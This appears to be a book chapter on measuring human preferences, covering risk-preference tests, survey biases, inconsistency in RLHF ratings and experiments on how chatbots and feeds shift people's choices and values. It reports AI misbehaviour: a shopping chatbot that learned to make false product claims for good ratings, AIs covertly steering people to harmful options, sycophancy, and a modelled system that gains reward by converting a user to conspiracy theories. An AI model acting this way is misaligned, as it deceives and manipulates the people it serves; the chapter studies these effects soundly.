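Economists usually measure risk preference with tasks that pay real money, because merely saying you would take a risk has no consequences. Psychologists more often ask people how willing they are to take risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used both methods with 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two measures came from questionnaires about attitudes. Nine came from tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The other eight recorded how often people said they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

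Psychologists judge such measures partly by retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, and convergent validity, which is how closely different measures of the same thing agree. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the usual rules of thumb, a correlation of 0.8 for retests and at least 0.5 between measures.

On average, the tasks correlated at only 0.06 with the attitude questionnaires and 0.08 with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants from most to least daring on each task, the rankings agreed little more than random ones would. The questionnaires agreed better with one another, though still only at 0.20. The researchers also extracted a general factor, a single score for what all 39 measures had in common. It reflected the questionnaires and reported habits but almost nothing from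 the tasks. Its retest correlation was 0.85 among 109 people who repeated everything six months later.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from long-running studies with 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability as the share of the differences between people not due to random error.

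| Kind of measure | Retest correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Agreement with measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different kinds correlated at only about 0.1 or less. Random error can explain just part of this. If a questionnaire and a task measured exactly the same trait, their errors would limit the correlation between them to the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

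√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

The actual figure is far lower, so the two methods probably measure largely different things. The tasks may partly measure how people respond to choice architecture, the way an experimenter arranges and presents the options. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. The tasks showed no such link on average, and their results varied widely with the choice architecture.

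Questionnaires are unlikely to agree with one another mostly because people repeat the same flattering picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues support this with evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. People's reports of their own impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with reports from others who know them, while tasks correlate with those reports at about 0.1. Self-reports still predict what people do rather poorly. In the Basel and Berlin study, attitudes correlated at only 0.13 with reported habits, and a more recent paper is titled *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*.

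These studies also don't show that asking people about their preferences is generally better than watching what they do. The tasks were short and artificial, and the sums at stake may have been too small for anyone to care about. The studies show that a few minutes of behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to someone's lasting preferences, but years of behaviour outside it may be a much better one. Questions about smoking, which ask people what they do, had a reliability of 0.91, higher than any kind of attitude question.

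### Why a dependable effect can make a poor test

Many laboratory tasks are unreliable because psychologists designed them to show what people have in common. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower if the word is the name of another colour. One large project repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found the effect every time. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that an effect replicates easily when it is similar for everyone, and this similarity makes it hard to rank people. They use the formula

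reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

Suppose the conflicting word slows people by 60 milliseconds on average, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10. Each measurement also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20, and nothing else changes between sessions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. With 50 participants, the experimenter can estimate the average to within about 3 milliseconds but can hardly tell who is slowed most. If true scores had a standard deviation of 40, the reliability would be 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400) = 0.8, but the estimate of the average would be half as precise.

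The same problem could affect research on preferences. An anchoring experiment may show that people in general pay more after seeing a high number, without showing how susceptible Ruth is. An app designed to correct for her biases would need information about her in particular. Better task design can help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

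### Birds, oil and imaginary money

Stated preferences have other faults, which economists know best from contingent valuation surveys. In these surveys, people say how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as an unspoilt coastline. A fierce dispute over the method followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, because legal damages could depend on the answers.

In Exxon-funded research, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the programme would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. People may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and named a sum that expressed how they felt about it. If so, their answers are poor evidence of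 how they would compare the three programmes.

Another possible explanation is that people thought all three numbers were small, because they were also told that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson replied to critics who said there were few other tests with separate groups by pointing to more than 30. More recent results have not settled the matter. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four different sizes, and their main results were ambiguous. Passing such a test is also not enough, because people may offer more for a larger programme but the increase can still be far too small.

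People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. Desvousges and his colleagues asked some people to accept or refuse a fixed price for saving the birds. About 30 per cent said yes to $250, and about 30 per cent to $1,000. Leaving out the answers of the few people who saw the highest price cut the estimated average by more than half.

Most people would probably not have paid $1,000 if someone had actually asked them for the money. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which combined 462 results from 87 studies, found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) found a smaller average bias of 21 per cent for ordinary products, so someone who would pay $30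 for a keyboard would say about $36. The bias was larger for expensive and specialist goods, which people buy less often.

Social desirability bias occurs when people give the answer that makes them look good. More people tell interviewers they voted than official counts show. The Saudi study of women's work checked for this bias with a list experiment, which let men report their views without revealing who held them. But a list experiment helps only if people have views to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later answers to the same question. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

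The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a blog post on survey design, reports that in research on these surveys, answers change too much with superficial details and too little with substantive ones. It warns that people who train AI systems now face the same problem.

### The ratings that train chatbots

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators choose the better of two answers to the same request, or score a single answer. A program called a reward model learns to predict these judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators' judgments are stated preferences. Developers usually model them as noisily rational choices, using the same formula that turned Ruth's choices of cake into a score.

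In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants made the same comparisons again three days later, and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had at first found one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had found it slightly better. An annotator who picks her favourite four times out of five, independently on each occasion, would agree with herself this often, since

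0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, which counted as a change if they said it the second time. But carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the changes, at least if annotators in other studies are similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and when they saw the same pair again much later, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. People may find it easier to judge similarity consistently than to judge consistently which answer they like.

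Even unstable feedback can correct a developer's assumptions, such as the assumption that people like answers tailored to them. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 39 per cent of comparisons and the impersonal one in 42 per cent. AI judges with access to the same personal information chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think such an annotator had no real preference about the exchange. But annotators in that collection usually saw answers from several chatbots at once, so a rating may have depended on the other answers shown.

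In the second collection, annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Some requests appeared in two wordings with the same meaning, and 17 per cent of annotators' paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points lower for harm, on average, than the other half. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

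Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. It suggests that errors may not cancel out when developers average the ratings, but part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may leave a larger share of lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces better reward models.

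How an answer appears on the screen can matter as much as its wording. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes reused an earlier answer to the same question. New answers appeared gradually as the chatbot wrote them, while reused answers appeared in a fraction of a second. A random draw decided which kind visitors saw. Excluding ties, reused answers were 26 percentage points less likely to win a vote.

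Chen and colleagues also compared votes on 265 texts that had appeared both ways. These texts won 57 per cent of the time when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Visitors were more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. They may have assumed that less work had gone into it, or found gradual text easier to follow. Either way, the votes partly reflected how the website displayed the text, so a developer would be wrong to treat them as judgments of the text alone.

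### Second thoughts about an AI's advice

Annotators usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with two versions of a shopping chatbot, using an AI model in place of human annotators. For one version, the model gave feedback immediately after each conversation. For the other, it first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

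Two hundred people then tried one of the chatbots. The experimenters gave each person a product requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
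|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, but the one trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims about the products. The second ratings fell because people learned the truth. What they wanted stayed the same because the experimenters had set the requirement. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but weaker evidence about choices where people have to work out what they want.

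*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed people's own use of chatbots for two weeks. A browser extension asked for a rating after a conversation and another when the person opened an email on a similar subject, on average 44 hours later. People rated 71 conversations twice. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then found out that the policy had been repealed.

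With only eight participants, this study mainly shows that researchers can collect delayed judgments in daily life. Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and that result was borderline (*p* = 0.045). The repeated questions may also have affected the answers. One participant said they had made her more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with her.

### Can better methods correct the answers?

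The simplest remedy is to ask more than once and average the answers. If one answer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* answers has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

provided that the errors are independent. Four repetitions of a task with a reliability of 0.25 would raise it to 0.57. But when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks, the retest correlation hardly improved, so the errors in practice may not be independent. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that is the same every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may always read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would look perfectly reliable.

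People are less tempted to name a generous sum when they may have to pay it. Real stakes work best for things an experimenter can sell, such as keyboards, and less well for the survival of a bird species. When economists can't use real payments, they sometimes warn people beforehand that others tend to overstate what they would pay, or count only the answers people say they are certain about. But incentives don't give people a clear view of what they want. Most of the tasks in the Basel and Berlin study paid real money, yet the tasks were still the least stable measures. Chatbot developers could create a modest stake by asking people to judge answers to their own questions, since people have a reason to want those answered well.

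Giving people more information and time to think addresses a different problem, that they may misjudge what an option will bring. Showing people the outcome helped with this in Liang and colleagues' study, but people also tend to blame good advice when bad luck leads to a bad outcome. If the outcome is simulated, whoever builds the simulation also decides which consequences people see. People who deliberate in a group may defer to the others, as Asch's students did. Some philosophers treat what a person would want after ideal reflection as a moral standard, but real deliberation always falls short of that ideal.

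Asking about regret shows whether people stand by a choice after living with it. A platform could ask its users the next morning whether they were glad they had watched so many videos. But choosing something can itself make people like it more, so they may report too little regret. Someone who decides against a school will also never know how a year there would have felt. And people can't regret following bad advice if they never discover it was bad.

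Combining surveys with behaviour is the most promising approach, because the two have different weaknesses. On the French website, slow answers did not detectably reduce a chatbot's chances of winning the vote, but each doubling of the wait for the first answers made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. This effect would not have shown up in the votes, because a delay that affects both answers gives neither an advantage. Counting further questions, however, would not have shown what visitors thought of either answer. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, browsing records helped explain changes in ratings by showing which other sources people had checked, though participants had to agree to share these records.

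Agreement between surveys and behaviour is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. For example, a friendly chatbot could get both good ratings and long conversations while leaving its users worse off. When surveys and behaviour conflict, a developer could train a model to predict people's survey answers from their behaviour and apply it to millions of users who never took the survey, but the model would reproduce any bias in the survey.

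## Do AI systems change what people want?

After using an AI system, Ruth may choose differently or answer a survey differently, but neither change proves that she wants something new. If a chatbot persuades her to take the school job, it may only have given her news about the bank or reminded her of her mother's health. Her wants have clearly changed only if she cares more about her family than she did before the conversation. If that change is gone by the next morning, it is hard to call it a changed preference.

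Researchers have measured AI's effects on people's choices, attitudes and values, and on their desire to use AI. They usually measured these effects within minutes of the person using the system, and only a few checked again weeks later.

### Choices made with an AI's advice

AI advice can have a very large effect on a choice between two reasonable options. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to tell causes from coincidences. The specialists analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running code, and then recommended a policy. According to the Russian news site The Insider, they were advising a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. They made four decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to measure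 productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists did not know about the coin toss.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a view a specialist had already stated, the specialist switched in 60 per cent of cases. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's points, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants in the choice blindness experiments had also defended choices that were not really theirs.

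The specialists probably did not want anything different afterwards. They had no personal stake in how a fictional cooperative measured its harvest, and if both options are defensible, it is reasonable to take the one a competent assistant argues for. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings. The agent's leaning made a difference of only 17 points in the final recommendation, and this difference was not statistically significant.

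People care more about their own money, but an AI's arguments can still change their financial choices by appealing to values they already hold. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical shares that were about equally good investments. Participants then discussed the shares with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. For half of them, the AI adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values but kept the evidence and recommendation the same. This raised the proportion who reconsidered their ranking from 35 to 59 per cent. Matching the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect.

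The participants who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. A company that looked only at those ratings would have missed the effect. The participants' values may not have changed. Someone who wants security in retirement may want it just as much after the conversation but have a new opinion about which share provides it.

An AI can also steer people towards options that are bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed imaginary financial and emotional decisions with an AI and rated their options before and after. Some of the AIs were instructed to push a harmful option without admitting it. In the financial decisions, 62 per cent of people who talked to such an AI shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those who talked to a neutral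 one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Giving the AI established psychological tactics made it no more effective. Because the decisions were imaginary, people had little reason to resist. A misleading argument can also change a rating by changing what people believe about an option, without changing what they want.

### Chats that bring choices closer together

A common worry is that ordinary chatbots push users further in the direction they already lean. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and support their views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including how much to save, how much to give to a stranger and how to divide money between a savings account and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either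 alone or after discussing the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes, as randomly assigned.

For each decision, the two economists compared people who had first leaned towards a high answer with people who had leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the average choices of these groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by

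0.113 + 0.103 = 0.216,

or about a fifth. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent had expected the gap to grow.

The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But the other 38 per cent probably included points the participant had overlooked. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more supportive, 77 per cent of its considerations favoured the participant's leaning. This version no longer moderated people's choices, but it didn't make them more extreme than deciding alone did. Participants found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version.

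This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots exaggerate what people already want. It does not show that chatbots have no effect on choices, because two groups that both move towards the chatbot's opinion will also end up closer together. Part of the effect may come from three tasks with only two options, where random changes of mind bring the groups closer. When the economists used participants' confidence instead of their choices for those tasks, the gap shrank by only 0.13 standard deviations. They also recorded each choice straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether a person who gave more to a stranger would do so again a month later.

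### Attitudes after writing with an AI

Much of the public discussion of AI's influence concerns political attitudes. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,500 participants to write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. The participants' attitudes moved towards that side (The Star, *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, 2026).

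Most people in the first experiment did not notice the bias, so the researchers expected a warning to help, as similar warnings do against misinformation. In a second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others afterwards. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, neither measure reduced the change in attitudes.

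If people had been influenced because they trusted the AI as a neutral source of facts, they should have discounted its suggestions once they were warned it was biased. The warnings failed, so self-persuasion is a better explanation. The participants were composing an argument, like the students in the tuition-fee experiment, and the writing assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did when people only read them. But the study measured what people thought of public policies soon after writing about them, and it does not establish whether they still thought so weeks later.

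### A change in values that fades

Values apply to many decisions, so an AI that changed them could affect choices it never discussed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for such a change in 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice to three people with real dilemmas. One dilemma, much like Ruth's, involved a better-paid job in another city and a partner who preferred to stay. After each piece of advice, the participants filled in a values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled various described people.

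Only the second dilemma involved AI. A random three-quarters of participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the chatbots made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The rest read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma.

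The questionnaire groups values into four kinds. Openness to change covers independence and novelty, self-enhancement covers success and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from all her scores, because someone who rates everything highly has not put any value first. They then calculated

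personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10,

where the weights are the numbers of questions about each kind of value. A score below zero means that the person puts social values ahead of personal ones, as all the groups did at the start.

After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who talked to a chatbot than among those who read the text (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). The effect was similar for all three chatbots and came mainly from higher scores for self-enhancement. People did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between chatbot users and readers was close to zero. About a third of the gap closed because readers' scores rose slightly, and the rest because chatbot users' scores fell.

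Talking also took about four minutes longer than reading, so Rahman and colleagues cannot say whether the conversation or the extra time made the difference. Either way, the effect faded quickly, which suggests that these people's values had not changed in a lasting way. A plausible explanation from query theory is that the conversation brought some of a person's existing reasons to mind and a new dilemma brought up others. A temporary effect can still matter if the person acts on it. Ruth, for example, could sign a contract during the short time that she favours salary over family.

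### Moral judgments two weeks later

Some effects last longer. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from the same large language model (LLM). One judged actions by whether they follow moral rules (deontology), and the other by their consequences for overall well-being (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again on their own.

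In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the act would bring too little benefit to justify it, so both principles reject it. Suppose a woman rejects the act in 90 per cent of the cases with little benefit and 60 per cent of those with a greater benefit. Her utilitarian inclination is the difference that the benefit makes,

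0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

Her deontological inclination is how often she rejects harm when consequences do not decide the matter,

0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86.

The two measures can therefore move separately, and they did. People who talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological, those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot became more utilitarian, and neither group declined on the other measure. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

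The first experiment had no group without a chatbot, but participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so either the chatbots or selective dropout must have caused the difference between the groups. (Of the 160 people who started, 34 did not complete all three rounds.) A bigger concern is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. They could have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent, without applying the principle to anything new.

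A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that used no chatbot and asked about 11 new policies, ranging from compulsory vaccination to gun restrictions. The deontological chatbot again strengthened people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination were less favourable to nearly all the policies. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced support by changing people's morality. The evidence that the inclination reduced support is weaker, because the experiment did not randomly assign people's inclinations, and people who hold firmly to moral rules may dislike new policies for other reasons. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect on support through changes in people's morality. People rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether any effect on their policy views lasted.

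Rahman and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which people had five-minute chats with a chatbot. When the chatbot was instructed to change their moral judgments, the change lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In both sets of lasting results, the chatbot argued for one side, whereas the chatbots whose effect vanished by the next task were instructed to stay neutral. The effects of persuasion may therefore last longer than those of a change in emphasis, but the studies also differed in their questions and in how much people talked, so this comparison is only suggestive.

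### Does talking to an AI make people want to do it again?

AI systems can also change how much people want AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied this with 1,951 people in three studies and another 981 people over 28 days. In the first study, a survey, 250 people said whom they would rather tell about a recent emotional experience. About three-quarters preferred an AI chatbot to another participant, a stranger. People who chose the AI mostly expected it to be less judgmental, while those who chose a human expected more emotional support.

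In the next two studies, with about 850 people each, participants made the same choice and then had a five-minute text conversation about the experience. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a human, regardless of their choice. One study used ChatGPT and the other used Claude. The chatbots and the human listeners received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

Among people who talked to an AI, only those who had chosen to do so enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a human. According to an automated rating, the chatbot's messages were about equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. But the conversation affected later choices in both groups. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent said they would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent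 of those who had talked to a human.

Most of the 25-point difference seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and became more willing to do it again. In that group, the share choosing an AI fell from 62 to 45.5 per cent. Among people who talked to an AI, it rose by only about 2 points, from 68 per cent, though the wording of the two questions differed slightly. Those who talked to a stranger had expected strangers to be judgmental and found them much less so. Those who talked to an AI also found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. These new beliefs could explain much of the effect in both directions, even if people wanted the same things from a listener as before.

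Five minutes is a short test, and people may just have favoured whatever they had tried most recently. Shi and colleagues therefore worked with OpenAI on a month-long trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics they were given, non-personal topics they were given, or anything they liked. Before and after the month, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

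| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4%, then 31.9% | 82.1%, then 76.5% |

People who used the chatbot daily for a month to discuss non-personal topics hardly changed whom they wanted to confide in, which is evidence against a simple effect of familiarity. People became less likely to choose a human when they had personal topics or a free choice of topic, but the decline in the free-choice group was not significantly different from that in the non-personal group. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjustment for their initial preference. This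 correlation may not be causal, because people who are growing attached to a chatbot may also tell it more about their feelings.

This trial is the strongest evidence that ordinary use of a chatbot can change a preference, because it combines random assignment with a month of use. However, more than 2,500 people enrolled, and the analysis covers only the 981 who kept to the schedule and completed the surveys. They may have liked chatbots more than those who dropped out. Shi and colleagues asked the final questions as the month of use ended, so they could not test whether the preference would last through a month without the chatbot. They also recorded whom people said they would choose, but not whom they actually turned to. Even at the end, far more people chose a human than an AI.

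Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes longitudinal studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. If people turn to AI because they have learned that it helps, they should keep enjoying it. Gausen compares the pattern to addiction. People became most attached to AI systems that were moderately relationship-seeking.

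### Advice that people rate highly and later regret

Experiments don't show how often AI has such effects in ordinary use. Tech Digest reported that Anthropic and researchers from the University of Toronto examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model sorted the conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, when a user asks about a difficult relationship, Claude might tell her to put self-protection ahead of communication, though she would not normally rank them that way.

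Conversations with severe potential for such harm were rare.

| Possible distortion | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users usually asked for this kind of help themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted the answer with little argument. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude they regretted it.

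Anthropic also looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But their ratings were worse than average when they appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or an unsuitable plan. Ratings stayed high when users had acted on false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. In the shopping experiment, too, people were satisfied with misleading advice until they learned how the purchase had turned out.

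The model judged each conversation separately, with no information about what the user had valued before, so the rates count conversations in which a change in preferences was likely, not people whose preferences changed. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and those who come back to complain are the ones who regret something. Among rated conversations, the proportion with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

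### Do feeds change tastes or only what people see?

Recommender systems influence people without talking to them. When an algorithm shows Ruth more political videos, she will probably watch more of them, just as she would eat more soup if the canteen served little else. This is a change in exposure. To show that her preferences have changed, an experimenter must find that she would choose differently from the same options, or that her opinions have changed.

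In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and varied whether its recommendations were balanced or favoured one political side. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. The experiments tested only short periods of viewing, so they cannot rule out a slow change over months.

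Longer experiments on real platforms have given mixed results. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. Over three months, this greatly changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

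During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had about 1,250 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. This shows that a feed can change how people feel. But a small change after ten days may reflect the posts people had just read more than any lasting preference.

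The best evidence that a feed's effects can outlast the algorithm comes from an experiment that Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran on X in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, including views on which policies mattered most and on the war in Ukraine, but it did not change which party users identified with. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

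The accounts people followed help explain this difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. They may have come to like the posts. Or they may not have made the effort to unfollow the accounts, just as inertia keeps employees in a default pension fund. Either way, turning off the algorithm did not give users the feed they would have had without it.

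## Which preferences should an AI system serve if it can change them?

Developers often aim to build AI systems that give people what they want, but this aim becomes unclear once a system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant cannot please both the earlier Alice and the present one. It could also soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats fast food happily and is satisfied with the assistant, but that outcome might have horrified the earlier Alice.

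### When converting Bob pays

Engineers usually model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, a series of steps. At each step the system acts, the action may change the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the system's actions can also change the person's cognitive state, θ. This state includes her preferences, beliefs, moods, and anything else that affects her evaluations. R_θ is the reward function she has in that state.

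In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if the system then does nothing. Bob scores the two actions differently when he is a conspiracy theorist than when he is not.

| | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
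| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, and maximises the total:

total = R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₁(step 2) + R_θ₂(step 3) + …

| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

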